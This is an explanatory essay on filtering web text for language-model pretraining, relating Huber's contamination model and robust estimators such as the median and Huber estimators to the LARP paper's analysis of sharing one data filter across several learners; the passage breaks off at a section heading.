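# One pretraining-data filter for many models: what robust statistics predicts and what experiments show

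## What a pretraining filter does, and what Huber's contamination model assumes

A pretraining filter is a rule that keeps some documents from a raw text corpus for training a language model and discards the rest. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Most of this text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl contains a lot of spam, navigation menus and repeated boilerplate, so developers usually discard most of the archive before training.

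Filtering at this scale is expensive, so developers often filter once and train several models on the result. Data providers also publish filtered corpora for anyone to use. The same corpus may then be used to train both a model small enough to run on a phone and a very large model for scientific work, and a filter that suits the first may not suit the second. How much worse is each model than it would be with a filter chosen for it alone?

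Robust statistics, the study of partly bad data, has precise terms for such questions. Many of them go back to a model of contaminated data that Peter Huber published in 1964. Huber was thinking of measurements with gross errors, so how far the theory applies to language models depends on what a filter does to a corpus.

### From web pages to training text

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline that later projects have followed closely. Their pool, the raw corpus before filtering, was all Common Crawl data from before 2023, which came to 200 billion documents, or about 240 trillion tokens. A program called resiliparse extracts the readable text from each page's HTML. The extraction method affects benchmark scores. In a comparison on models of 1.4 billion parameters, training on resiliparse text gave a score of 24.1 on the team's core benchmark average, where 0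 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 20.7 for the ready-extracted text that Common Crawl supplies.

Simple rules then remove whole documents. One scores how likely each document is to be English and drops those below a threshold. Another drops documents in which too many lines, paragraphs or short word sequences repeat. A third drops any document with fewer than two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "with". Li and colleagues adopted rules like these from RefinedWeb, a 2023 web dataset. Deduplication then removes copies and near-copies.

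The last step is what people usually mean by a quality filter. It scores each document and keeps those above a cutoff. Li and colleagues trained fastText, a small, fast text classifier, on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of what they wanted, namely instruction-and-answer texts from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half were ordinary web pages that had passed the rules. The classifier's score measures only how much a new document resembles the first half. The team kept the top 10% of documents and named the result DCLM-Baseline.

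*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) ran the same code on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the pool and measured how much text remained. The first three rows below each show one rule applied alone to the raw sample.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English rule | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule | 45.3% |
| Common-word rule | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb (these rules and similar ones together) | 13% |
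| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then deduplication and the classifier) | 2.1% |

The rules overlap heavily. A page in Korean, for example, fails both the English rule and the common-word rule because it isn't in English. If the three single rules removed text independently, only about 6% would pass all three, but 13% passes these and several more. The step from 13% to 2.1% keeps about 16% of the tokens rather than 10%, because the top-tenth cutoff applies to documents and the table measures tokens. The pipeline keeps slightly less of the full pool than of the sample. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the original. Duplicates probably explain some of the difference, since a small random sample contains proportionally fewer of them.

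The quality filter requires a choice of positive examples and a cutoff, and Li and colleagues tested both choices on a model of 6.9 billion parameters. Replacing their positive examples with more conventional ones, such as Wikipedia, lowered the core average by 3.5 to 6.3 points. Keeping 20% of documents instead of 10% lowered it by 2.3 points. Keeping 15% also did worse than 10% on the core tasks, but its average over all 53 tasks was 0.1 points higher. The best cutoff can therefore depend on which tasks one counts, even for a single model.

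Other pipelines have the same parts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, starts with 252.6 billion documents, of which 38.8 billion remain after the rules and 9.7 billion after deduplication. The Olmo team then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. It replaced the flat cutoff with a graded curve, which in one example drops the bottom 40% of documents and repeats the top 5% seven times. *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous, with differences mainly in how aggressively they filter. That description fits the rules better than the classifier, because the choice of positive examples affected Li and colleagues' results more than the cutoff did.

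### One filtered corpus, several models

The Olmo team pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model on the same data mix, so the pipeline acted as a shared filter. A developer can instead choose a per-model filter to suit a single model, but then has to repeat the search, and often much of the processing, for each model.

Some evidence suggests that models of different sizes can share a filter with little loss in performance. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of curating data at several scales and found that results on smaller models correlated closely with results on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The correlation was 0.84 for models of 412 million parameters and 0.98 for models of 2.8 billion. However, the benchmark's design limits what these results show about sharing. At every scale, the pool was about 57 times larger than the number of training tokens, so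 a given filter left each model with roughly the same amount of text relative to the number of tokens it trained on. In practice, a shared corpus has one fixed size, so a small training run may use only part of it, while a large one has to repeat documents.

### Huber's model of contaminated data

Huber's model treats a dataset as a set of independent draws from a mixture:

F = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Here P is the distribution one wants to learn about, Q is any other distribution, and ε, the contamination rate, is the share of data that comes from Q. Each observation comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε, and nobody records which. The statistician assumes something about P, for instance that it is a normal distribution with an unknown centre, but nothing about Q. Q could produce mild noise, or it could produce identical values placed where they distort the estimate most.

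For a text corpus, P would stand for the documents a model should learn from, Q for everything else the crawler collected, and ε for the share of documents that come from Q. Web text fits this model only loosely. Web documents are not independent draws. Removing exact copies alone cut the Olmo corpus by two thirds, even after rule-based filtering. There is also no single P, because a page of Python code or Bulgarian belongs to one model's target distribution but is useless for another. Huber's model also divides data into good and bad, but a language model may still learn something from a poor page. Mohri and colleagues found that large models with enough training benefit from text that the usual filters discard.

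A pipeline also discards usable text, so its keep rate doesn't determine ε. DCLM-Baseline leaves out about 98% of the pool, including surplus copies of good pages, competent writing in other languages, and many acceptable English pages that scored below the top tenth. Nobody has measured ε for Common Crawl, and it has no single value without agreement on P.

### The mean, the median and the worst case

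Q is unknown, and a procedure that works well against one kind of contamination may fail against another. Huber therefore judged every estimator by its worst case. A minimax estimator minimizes the largest error over all the contaminations that the model allows.

The standard example is estimating the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Suppose the true centre is 0 and a tenth of the data is bad and lies 10 standard deviations above it. The mean of the mixture is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, which is off by a full standard deviation even with unlimited data. If the bad points were 1,000 standard deviations away, the mean would be off by 100. Because the model doesn't limit how far away the bad points can be, the mean's worst-case error is infinite for any contamination fraction ε above zero.

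The median behaves differently. If 900 of 1,000 observations are good and the 100 bad ones all lie far to the right, the median is roughly the 500th value in order. This is also the 500th of the 900 good values, 55.6% of the way up the good data. In a normal distribution, that point lies 0.14 standard deviations above the centre. Moving the bad points further out doesn't change the median, because it depends on how many values lie on each side, not on how far away they are. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives the general calculation. When all the contamination is on one side, the median b solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal distribution below b. Its largest error is therefore Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

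| Contamination rate ε | Error of the mean, bad points 10 standard deviations away | Largest possible error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.97 |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | unlimited |

No estimator beats the last column. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) sketches the kind of argument that shows why. Two normal distributions whose centres are 0.28 standard deviations apart overlap in all but a ninth of their area. An adversary who controls a tenth of the data (ε = 0.1) can add to each distribution the part that only the other has, which makes the two mixtures identical. No amount of data can then reveal which centre is the true one, so any estimate misses one of them by at least 0.14 standard deviations. Huber singled out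 the median because, as Adrover and Ruiz (2025) recall in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, it minimises the maximum bias among estimators that shift along with the data.

More data therefore reduces only part of the error. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), the median's squared error is of order 1/n + ε² when n is the number of observations and ε is below one fifth. With a million observations and ε = 0.1, the first term is a ten-thousandth of the second, so collecting another million would barely reduce the error.

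The median is safer than the mean when data are contaminated, but on clean normal data it needs about 57% more observations to reach the same precision. This is why statisticians did not abandon the mean, and why Huber constructed estimators that lie between the two.

### Why the guarantee ends at one half

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad data that can make its error arbitrarily large. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, since a single extreme value can do this. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2, and Davies and Gather (2005) prove in *Breakdown and groups* that no estimator that shifts along with the data has a higher one.

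Their six-number example shows why. Half the sample is 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and the other half is the same three numbers with a large amount λ added to each. Either trio could be the genuine one. An estimate near the first trio is wrong by about λ if the second is genuine, and an estimate halfway between them is wrong by about λ/2 in either case. λ can be arbitrarily large, so the error can be too. The same holds for Huber's mixture at ε = 1/2, where Q can be a shifted copy of P. A larger sample then makes it clearer that the data forms two equal groups, but not which group is genuine.

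The one-half limit applies only when the sample is the sole source of information, so it need not rule out filtering web text, where the useful share may well be under a half. Davies and Gather note that prior knowledge of the range in which the centre lies can raise the breakdown point to 1. They also suggest that one might find a small subset of data lying very close to a straight line even when 99% of the data is noise. A pretraining filter relies on similar outside knowledge. The classifier in DCLM-Baseline starts from some 200,000 documents that people chose as examples of good text, so it does not have to infer from the crawl alone which documents are good. Any assurance then rests on those examples, and no theorem in robust statistics guarantees their quality.

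### Harsher adversaries and more dimensions

Under strong contamination, an adversary inspects the n observations and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary values. Huber's model is milder because the adversary chooses Q without seeing the sample, and can add bad points but not remove good ones. The median is robust under both models, and Diakonikolas and Kane show that its error under strong contamination is still at most proportional to ε. Strong contamination is the closer match for poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants data in a corpus.

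Dimension is a bigger obstacle than the choice of adversary. Documents are high-dimensional, and a language model has billions of parameters to estimate. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that if one takes the median of each coordinate separately, the error can grow like ε√d in d dimensions. Tukey's median, another generalisation of the one-dimensional median, keeps the error proportional to ε, but computing it is intractable in general. It is also less robust than the one-dimensional median. Adrover and Ruiz put its largest error at 0.28 when ε = 0.1, twice the one-dimensional figure, and its breakdown point at one third.

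High dimension also makes bad points hard to spot one at a time. In 10,000 dimensions, an ordinary draw from a standard normal distribution lies about 100 standard deviations from the centre, so a bad point at that distance does not stand out. If a tenth of the data consists of such points, all in one direction, they shift the mean by 10 standard deviations. A pretraining classifier scores each document separately, so it could plausibly have a similar weakness, but this result is about distances in normal distributions and does not prove anything about text.

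### Choosing the estimator and choosing the data

In Huber's theory, the contaminated data is given, and the statistician chooses the estimator that is least harmed by it. In shared filtering, the learners are fixed, and the data provider chooses the data. A learner here is any training or estimation procedure that turns a dataset into a model or an estimate. *LARP* (Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov, 2025) starts its theory of shared filters from this contrast. A statistician who sees the mean fail can switch to the median, but a data provider can only remove documents, because it doesn't control which procedures people run on the corpus after they download it.

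Statisticians have long been wary of cleaning data before estimating from it. Loh lists the standard objections: outliers are hard to recognise without already having a robust estimate, several outliers can hide one another, and wrongly rejecting data points distorts the remaining sample.

When several people use the same cleaned data, a cutoff that helps one can hurt another. In the earlier example of a normal distribution with a tenth of the points bad, if the provider knows the true centre, which is a generous assumption, deleting everything more than 3 standard deviations from it caps the mean's error at about 0.3. The error is largest when the remaining bad points all lie just inside the cutoff on one side. Tightening the cutoff to 1 standard deviation lowers the cap to 0.14, as good as the median achieved with no filter. But it also deletes about a third of the good observations, all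 from the tails. A user who wants to estimate the spread would then compute a standard deviation of about 0.54 instead of the true value of 1, even if the original data had contained no bad points.

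## One filter for several estimators of a mean

Different cutoffs suit someone estimating a mean and someone estimating a spread, because they want different numbers from the same data. LARP (Learner-Agnostic Robust data Prefiltering) begins with a less obvious case, in which all the users want to estimate the centre of a normal distribution but their estimators differ in how strongly they react to bad data. Minchev and colleagues conclude that sharing a filter makes such users' estimates somewhat less accurate than giving each user a separate one. Their theorems don't prove this, and in this problem one very narrow filter works almost equally well for all of their estimators.

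### Worst-case risk and the price of sharing

In LARP, a filter F takes a dataset S and returns a part of it, F(S). It may look at the whole dataset before choosing what to delete, but it can't edit or repeat anything. (The graded curve in Olmo 3, which repeats the best documents, therefore falls outside the definition.) Each learner l in a fixed set L then works from F(S), and its risk R_l(F) measures how wrong the result is. For an estimate of a centre θ, the risk is the squared distance between the estimate and θ. The provider looks for the filter with the smallest worst-case risk:

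R_agn(F) = max over l in L of R_l(F)

Minchev and colleagues split this quantity in two:

max R_l(F) = min R_l(F) + (max R_l(F) − min R_l(F))

The first term is the risk of the best learner in the set, which is close to what classical robust statistics tries to minimize. The second is the spread in risk between the best and worst learners. The paper treats this spread as the added difficulty of serving different learners at once.

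The price of sharing is a separate quantity. Let F_l* be the filter that gives learner l its lowest risk, chosen from the same family of filters as F. The price is then

P(F) = (1/|L|) × the sum over l of U(R_l(F), R_l(F_l*))

where |L| is the number of learners and U converts the two risks into a loss. In their experiments with real data, Minchev and colleagues take U to be the relative increase in risk. For estimating a mean, Minchev and colleagues use the plain difference between the two risks.

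The spread compares learners with each other on the same filtered data, while the price compares each learner with itself under a different filter. Suppose two learners have risks of 1 and 5 under the shared filter, and neither would do better with a filter of its own. The spread is 4 and the price is zero. If instead both have a risk of 3 under the shared filter and each would have a risk of 1 under its own, the spread is zero but the price, measured as a difference, is 2. A large spread is therefore not evidence that sharing a filter raises risk. This distinction matters for almost everything that LARP's theory of mean estimation seems to imply.

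### Huber estimators, from the median to the mean

The learners in this problem are Huber estimators, the family that Huber placed between the mean and the median. Each has a parameter δ > 0. The estimate is the value t that minimises the total of H_δ(x − t) over all observations x, where

H_δ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ δ, and δ(|u| − δ/2) otherwise

The penalty is quadratic for observations within δ of t and linear for those further away. Each observation therefore pulls t towards itself with a force equal to its distance from t, up to a maximum of δ. The estimate is the value of t at which the pulls from above and below balance. When δ is very large, no observation reaches the maximum and the estimate is the mean. As δ shrinks towards zero, every observation pulls with practically the same force, so only the number on each side matters and the estimate approaches the median.

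The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 have a median of 3 and a mean of 20. With δ = 10, their Huber estimate is 5, the point where the distances above and below balance once each is capped at 10. The four small numbers lie 4, 3, 2 and 1 below it, for a total of 10, and the 90 lies 85 above it, which is capped at 10. Replacing the 90 with 9,000 would leave the Huber estimate at 5 but raise the mean to 1,802.

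A statistician would normally choose δ based on the expected amount of contamination. As *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) recounts, Huber assumed symmetric errors and derived the δ that gives the smallest worst-case variance at each contamination rate ε. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives a δ of about 1.14 standard deviations. In LARP the users' values of δ are already fixed, and some may be far too large for the data.

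### The quantile filter and its guarantee

One filter that Minchev and colleagues study is a version of an old rule for discarding the tails of a sample. It ranks the observations from smallest to largest and keeps those whose distance in rank from the middle is within a fraction p of the sample size, where p is between 0 and 1/2. With 1,000 observations and p = 0.4, it keeps ranks 101 to 899 and deletes about a tenth of the data at each end.

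Their main result for this filter is Theorem 4.4 in the journal version of the paper. The good data come from a normal distribution with centre θ and standard deviation σ, and ε is below 2/7. If the number of observations n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − η every Huber estimator in the set satisfies

(estimate − θ)² ≤ C × [(ε² + log(1/η)/n)σ² + the largest δ² in the set]

for some constant C. The part in round brackets resembles the usual bound for robust estimation. The last term depends only on the users' estimators, and it grows with the least robust of them.

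The proof starts from the known result that the median of the contaminated sample lies within a constant times (ε + √(log(1/η)/n))σ of the true centre. The quantile filter deletes equally many observations from both ends, so it doesn't change the median. A Huber estimate also can't lie further than δ from the median of the data it is computed from. Suppose it lay more than δ above the median. Then more than half of the observations, counting the median itself, would lie more than δ below the estimate, and each would pull it down with the maximum force, δ. The remaining observations would be too few to balance that, since none can pull harder than δ. So the estimate's distance from the true centre is at most δ plus the median's error, and squaring this bound gives the theorem.

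Only the claim about the median depends on how the bad data arise. In the version they presented at an ICML workshop in 2025, Minchev and colleagues assume that the data follow Huber's mixture. In the version they published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, they assume strong contamination.

The median's error is about twice as large under the harsher assumption. If an adversary replaces the 100 smallest of 1,000 observations with very large values, the 500th value of the new sample is the 600th of the original, which for a normal distribution lies 0.25 standard deviations above the centre. The corresponding error under Huber's model with ε = 0.1 was 0.14. The larger error is still roughly proportional to ε when ε is small, so the theorem keeps the same form. According to a result in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, the median's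 squared error remains bounded for every ε below one half and grows like log(1/(1 − 2ε)) as ε approaches one half, so the limit of 2/7 is not a property of the median.

### What the bound implies about sharing

The cutoff p does not appear in the theorem's bound. The argument about the distance between a Huber estimate and the median applies to any dataset, including the raw one, so the same bound holds if the provider deletes nothing. We therefore can't use the bound to tell a good filter from a bad one, let alone a shared filter from a private one.

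The bound is also very loose for users with a large δ. For the mean, δ is unlimited and so is the bound, yet the mean of quantile-filtered data, called the trimmed mean, is one of the best-understood robust estimators. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, bound its error under strong contamination without any term like δ². They delete slightly more than εn observations from each end. With 10,000 observations, ε = 0.05 and a failure probability of 1%, they would delete the 506 smallest and the 506 largest. They prove that no estimator can do better by more than a constant factor under their general assumptions, which allow much heavier tails than the normal distribution's.

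For normal data, *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) gives the trimmed mean an unavoidable error of order ε√log(1/ε), compared with order ε for the median. Ignoring constants, the extra factor is only about 1.7 at ε = 0.05. A provider who trims lightly might therefore leave people who use the mean with slightly more error than people who use the median, but far less than the δ² term suggests.

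The increase in risk from sharing a filter can't be negative, because F_l* is by definition the best filter for learner l in the family the shared filter comes from, but it could be zero. To prove that sharing increases risk, one would have to show that no single filter is close to the best for every learner at once. An upper bound on the risk under one filter can't show this.

Minchev and colleagues calculate how much users lose by sharing a filter for mean estimation, and use the result in a game about splitting the cost of filtering. They don't have the actual risks, so they use the theorem's upper bound "as proxy". If one user has δ = 0.01 and another has δ = 1, the calculation assigns both the bound for δ = 1 under a shared filter, but the bound for their own δ under private filters. Leaving out the constant C, the first user appears to lose 1² − 0.01², or almost one squared standard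 deviation, by sharing. However, the proof bounds each estimator by its own δ under the shared filter too. The first user's estimate is within 0.01 of the median in both cases, and the calculated loss comes entirely from assigning that user the bound for the other user's δ.

### The coin-flip example

Proposition 4.1 in the same paper looks like stronger evidence because it gives a lower bound. The data are zeros and ones, and the task is to estimate the share of ones. With ε = 0.1, the true share is either 0.45 or 0.55. If it is 0.45, the adversary adds bad data that are 95% ones, and the share of ones in the mixture is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.5. If it is 0.55, the adversary adds bad data that are 5% ones, and the share is again 0.5, so nobody can tell the two cases apart, however much data there is.

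Three users receive the filtered data. One computes the median, another a Huber estimate with δ = 1/4, and the third the mean. A filter can only delete zeros or ones, so it can only change the share of ones that remain. For each estimator, the table shows the larger of its errors in the two cases.

| What the filter leaves | Median | Huber estimate with δ = 1/4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half ones (nothing deleted) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
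| 60% ones | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Only ones | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the provider deletes nothing, the mean is off by only 0.05, and no method can guarantee a smaller error here. But the worst-case risk is large under every filter, and it doesn't shrink as ε shrinks. Minchev and colleagues conclude from this that any useful bound on the worst-case risk must account for the set of learners.

That conclusion is right, but the example doesn't show that sharing a filter increases error. The median of a set of zeros and ones is 0 or 1, so when the true proportion of ones is near one half, the median misses it by about one half under every filter, including one made for the median alone. (When exactly half the data are ones, any value between 0 and 1 is a median, and the paper uses 0.) The other two estimators do best when the provider deletes nothing, and the median does at least as well then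 as under any other filter. Deleting nothing is therefore the best choice for all three, and sharing that filter adds no error. The worst-case risk is high because two of the three estimators suit the task badly.

The last row of the table illustrates a point that Minchev and colleagues make. If the filter leaves only ones, all three users get the same answer and the spread is zero, but all three are equally wrong. A filter that removes disagreement between learners is useful only if the remaining data give an answer close to the truth.

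### A filter narrow enough for every estimator

For normal data, a filter can make the estimators agree on a value close to the true mean. The argument for this uses the quantile filter from the LARP paper, with a much smaller p, but is not itself in that paper.

Every Huber estimate lies between the smallest and largest observations it is based on. If it lay above them all, every observation would pull it down. So the provider can limit the error of every Huber estimator by keeping only values in a narrow range around the median, as long as the whole range is close to the true centre.

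Suppose an adversary replaces 50 of 1,000 observations from a normal distribution (ε = 0.05), and the filter then keeps only those whose rank is within 50 of the middle (p = 0.05). That leaves about 100 observations, none of them above the 550th smallest value of the contaminated sample. This value can't exceed the 600th smallest value of the original sample, because at least 550 of the 600 smallest original observations are still there. In a normal distribution, 60% of the values lie below a point 0.25 standard deviations above the centre. The same argument applies at the lower end. Sampling error aside, every kept observation, and so every Huber estimate, therefore lies within 0.25 standard deviations of the true centre, whatever δ is.

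For any p + ε below one half, the limit is Φ⁻¹(1/2 + p + ε) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a share q of the standard normal distribution lies. The table gives the limit for ε = 0.05.

| Share p | Data kept | Largest possible error of any Huber estimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 1.64 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.25 |
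| 0.01 | 2% | 0.15 |
| close to 0 | almost nothing | 0.13 |

These figures assume strong contamination. Under Huber's milder model, the limit for p = 0.05 is 0.20 instead of 0.25. By comparison, the argument behind Theorem 4.4 gives a limit of 1.13 standard deviations for an estimator with δ = 1 (1 for δ, plus 0.13 for the median) and no limit for the mean.

No method can guarantee a better result than the last row of the table, because an adversary who replaces 5% of the data can make two normal distributions with centres 0.25 standard deviations apart indistinguishable. This limit also applies to a private filter followed by a Huber estimator, since together they are one method of estimating the centre from the contaminated data. So if we judge each user by the worst contamination and there is plenty of data, a private filter can beat the shared one only by a margin that goes to zero as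 p shrinks. This holds for every Huber estimator, from the median to the mean.

With limited data, sampling error also matters. A very narrow quantile filter turns every estimator into nearly the median, which is less precise than the mean on clean data. For 10,001 clean observations with a standard deviation of 1, the estimator's variance rises by a factor of π/2, from 0.000100 to 0.000157. Someone who uses the mean would be right to object to this filter if they knew the data were clean.

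Even light contamination makes the objection unimportant. At ε = 0.05, the squared error from contamination can reach 0.016, more than 250 times the increase in variance. A result in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) implies that contamination dominates the error once ε² exceeds roughly 1/n, or a contamination rate of about 1% for 10,001 observations.

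The provider can avoid most of the efficiency loss too, because LARP's definition doesn't require the kept range to lie around the median. The provider could compute any estimate from the raw data, such as a Huber estimate with a well-chosen δ, and keep only the observation closest to it. Every Huber estimator then returns that observation. Near the centre of 10,001 normal observations, neighbouring values are typically about 0.00025 standard deviations apart, compared with a standard error of 0.01 for the mean, so every user gets practically the provider's own estimate. If filters may be this extreme, the best shared filter is about as good for every user as the best estimator the provider can think of.

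### The gap in the simulation

Minchev and colleagues also ran a simulation that at first appears to contradict this result. They drew samples of 10,001 observations, with the good data from a standard normal distribution and the bad data from a normal distribution with the same spread but a different centre. They tried 50 positions for that centre, up to 10 standard deviations away, and took the worst. One of the two users had δ = 0.01, which makes the estimator practically the median, and the other had a δ between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.2, the difference between the two users' squared errors grew as their values of δ moved apart, to a maximum of roughly 0.014.

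Minchev and colleagues tested three filters: the quantile filter, one that deletes observations too many standard deviations from the sample mean, and one that deletes observations too far from the median, measured in units of the median absolute deviation, a robust measure of spread. The size of the gap varied with the filter. They interpret the results as confirming that differences between learners make the guarantees for all of them inherently worse.

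However, they measured the spread, not the loss from sharing a filter. For the quantile filter, that loss must be close to zero in this simulation. The filter leaves the median in place for every p, and the first user's estimate is always within 0.01 of the median, so the choice of p barely affects that user. The provider can therefore choose the best p for the second user, who then loses nothing by sharing. The two estimators may still differ in accuracy, but they would differ just as much if each had its own quantile filter.

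The spread also shrinks when the filter is narrower. If a fifth of the data is bad and all of it lies far to the right, the median's squared error is 0.102 for every p. The squared error is larger for the user with δ = 1, and the difference can be calculated.

| Share p | Data kept | Additional squared error with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.001 |

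A gap of 0.014 is about what one would expect from a quantile filter with p between 0.1 and 0.2. A search that allowed narrower filters would have produced a much smaller gap.

This reasoning doesn't directly apply to the other two filters, which can delete more observations on one side than on the other and so move the median. They also had lower worst-case risks than the quantile filter in the simulation, probably because the bad data always formed a single cluster. A cutoff based on distance can remove such a cluster almost completely once it is far enough away. Within such a family of filters, two users may well prefer different cutoffs, and sharing one would then reduce accuracy for at least one of them. But this loss comes from restricting the provider to one family of filters. A provider free to use any filter could take the most accurate estimate that any of these procedures produces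 and keep only the observations next to it.

### Users who need more than the centre

The narrow filter works because the mean and median of a normal distribution are equal. They differ in a skewed distribution, such as waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a median of 0.69. A narrow filter around that median would give every user an answer near 0.69, even if the data were clean.

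If all the users want the mean, the provider can fix this by instead keeping the observations around a robust estimate of the mean, such as the trimmed mean. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) proves that a simple variant of the trimmed mean is minimax optimal for every distribution with a finite variance, even under strong contamination. The guarantee is weaker than for normal data. According to de Juan and Mazuelas, the best possible error for this broad class is of order √ε rather than ε. At ε = 0.05, that is 0.22 instead of 0.05, ignoring constants. But private filters have the same limit, so sharing a filter still adds very little to the users' error.

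The repair fails when the users want to estimate different quantities. If one wants the mean waiting time, which is 1, and another wants the median, which is about 0.69, a filter that keeps only observations near one of these values misleads the user who wants the other. The problem is worse for a user who wants the spread of the data, because the quantile filter with p = 0.05 reduces a true standard deviation of 1 to about 0.07 even when the data are clean.

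Training a language model is much closer to what this last user does than to estimating a centre. A single number can summarise the centre of a normal distribution, so a provider who has already worked it out can delete nearly everything else without making estimates of the centre worse. No single document can summarise a corpus in this way. A model learns to predict text about chemistry from text about chemistry, and learns to handle rare words and unusual sentences from documents that contain them. If a provider kept only the few pages nearest to some typical page, all models trained on them would learn from the same narrow material, and all would be poor, like the three estimators that received nothing but ones.

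A pretraining filter therefore has to leave a large and varied body of text. This makes a conflict between models possible again, since one model may need text that another can do without. Classifiers for images and census records also have to learn from many varied examples, and in experiments with them, Minchev and colleagues measured a loss from sharing one filter.

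## Learners that need volume and learners that need clean data

A filter that removes bad documents nearly always removes some good ones too, and how much that matters depends on the learner. A strict filter helps a learner that makes large errors after training on a little bad data, even when the filter discards a lot of usable text. If bad data hardly affects the learner, strict filtering mostly just shrinks the training set. Minchev and colleagues describe this conflict in a second theoretical model, which they added in the journal version of the LARP paper. Unlike their theorem on Huber estimators, this model doesn't assume a particular kind of data or family of learners.

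### An imperfect filter and a two-part bound

The provider has n data points, of which a share ε is bad, and the filter removes a share p of all the points. Until no bad points are left, a share t of the removed points is bad, so the last bad point is removed when p = ε/t. For example, if n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and t = 0.5, removing 1,000 points takes out 500 bad ones and 500 good ones. Removing 2,000 takes out all 1,000 bad points and 1,000 good ones, and any further removal takes out only good data.

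A filter that deleted points at random would have t = ε, because the removed points would have the same contamination rate as the rest. The theorem assumes t > ε, which means filtering lowers the contamination rate.

Each learner's error then satisfies, with high probability,

error ≤ A × (share of bad data left) + B / √(number of points left)

The constant A measures how much bad data hurts the learner, and B measures how much data it needs. Minchev and colleagues took inspiration for this form from older bounds in learning theory, such as those Michael Kearns and Ming Li published in 1988. More data shrinks only the second part, as with the median's error under Huber's model.

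### Why partial cleaning is never best for one learner

For a single learner, the bound is always lowest either with no filter or with a filter that removes all the bad data. To see why, write v = 1/√(1 − p), which equals 1 when the filter removes nothing and grows as it removes more. As long as some bad data remains, the bound is

At + (B/√n)v − A(t − ε)v²

The coefficient of v² is negative because t is larger than ε, so the graph is a parabola that opens downwards. Its lowest point over any interval is therefore at one end.

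For example, when a filter with t = 0.12 removes the first 1,000 of 10,000 points, the contamination rate falls only from 10% to 9.8%. Removing the last 1,000 points needed to clean the data lowers it from 4.5% to zero, because the same number of bad points is a larger share of the much smaller dataset that remains. Losing volume also hurts more towards the end, but for a learner with a large A the benefit of cleaner data grows faster. Stopping halfway therefore gives up a lot of data for little improvement.

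At the two ends, the bound is

- Aε + B/√n with no filter
- B/√(n(1 − ε/t)) with all bad data removed

Theorem 4.6 in the LARP paper states that some filter achieves a worst-case risk no higher than the smallest of three expressions. The first is the no-filter bound for the worst learner. The second is a looser version of the full-removal bound, with n(t − ε) under the root, which is valid but higher than necessary by a factor of 1/√t. The third comes from the peak of the parabola. The no-filter bound is a point on the same curve, so the third expression can never be lower and never changes the minimum. The theorem therefore compares only two options, filtering nothing and removing everything bad.

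### A fragile learner and a tolerant one

Suppose n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and B = 1 for two learners. One is fragile, with A = 1, and the other is tolerant, with A = 0.001.

| | No filter | All bad data removed, t = 0.5 | All bad data removed, t = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points left | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1,667 |
| Bound for the fragile learner | 0.110 | 0.0112 | 0.0245 |
| Bound for the tolerant learner | 0.0101 | 0.0112 | 0.0245 |

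With t = 0.5, removing all the bad points cuts the fragile learner's bound to about a tenth and raises the tolerant learner's bound by about 11%. With t = 0.12, the filter has to discard 83% of the data to remove them all. The fragile learner's bound still falls a lot, but the tolerant learner's bound rises by about 140%.

The two learners have the same bound on clean data, so the conflict comes from the good data that the filter removes along with the bad. Of the 8,333 points the second filter discards, 7,333 are good.

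The bound slightly overstates this harm because its second part counts every remaining point as useful volume, including the bad ones. A perfect filter (t = 1) would remove only the 1,000 bad points but still raise the tolerant learner's bound by 4%. Whether bad points supply useful volume depends on the data.

Full removal lowers the bound only for learners whose sensitivity A exceeds a threshold, which can be found by setting the two ends of the curve equal. For this dataset, the threshold is 0.012 when t = 0.5 and 0.145 when t = 0.12, so a learner with A = 0.05 would benefit from the first filter but not the second. Two learners may therefore both benefit from an accurate filter when only the more sensitive one benefits from a crude filter.

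### Choosing for the worst case

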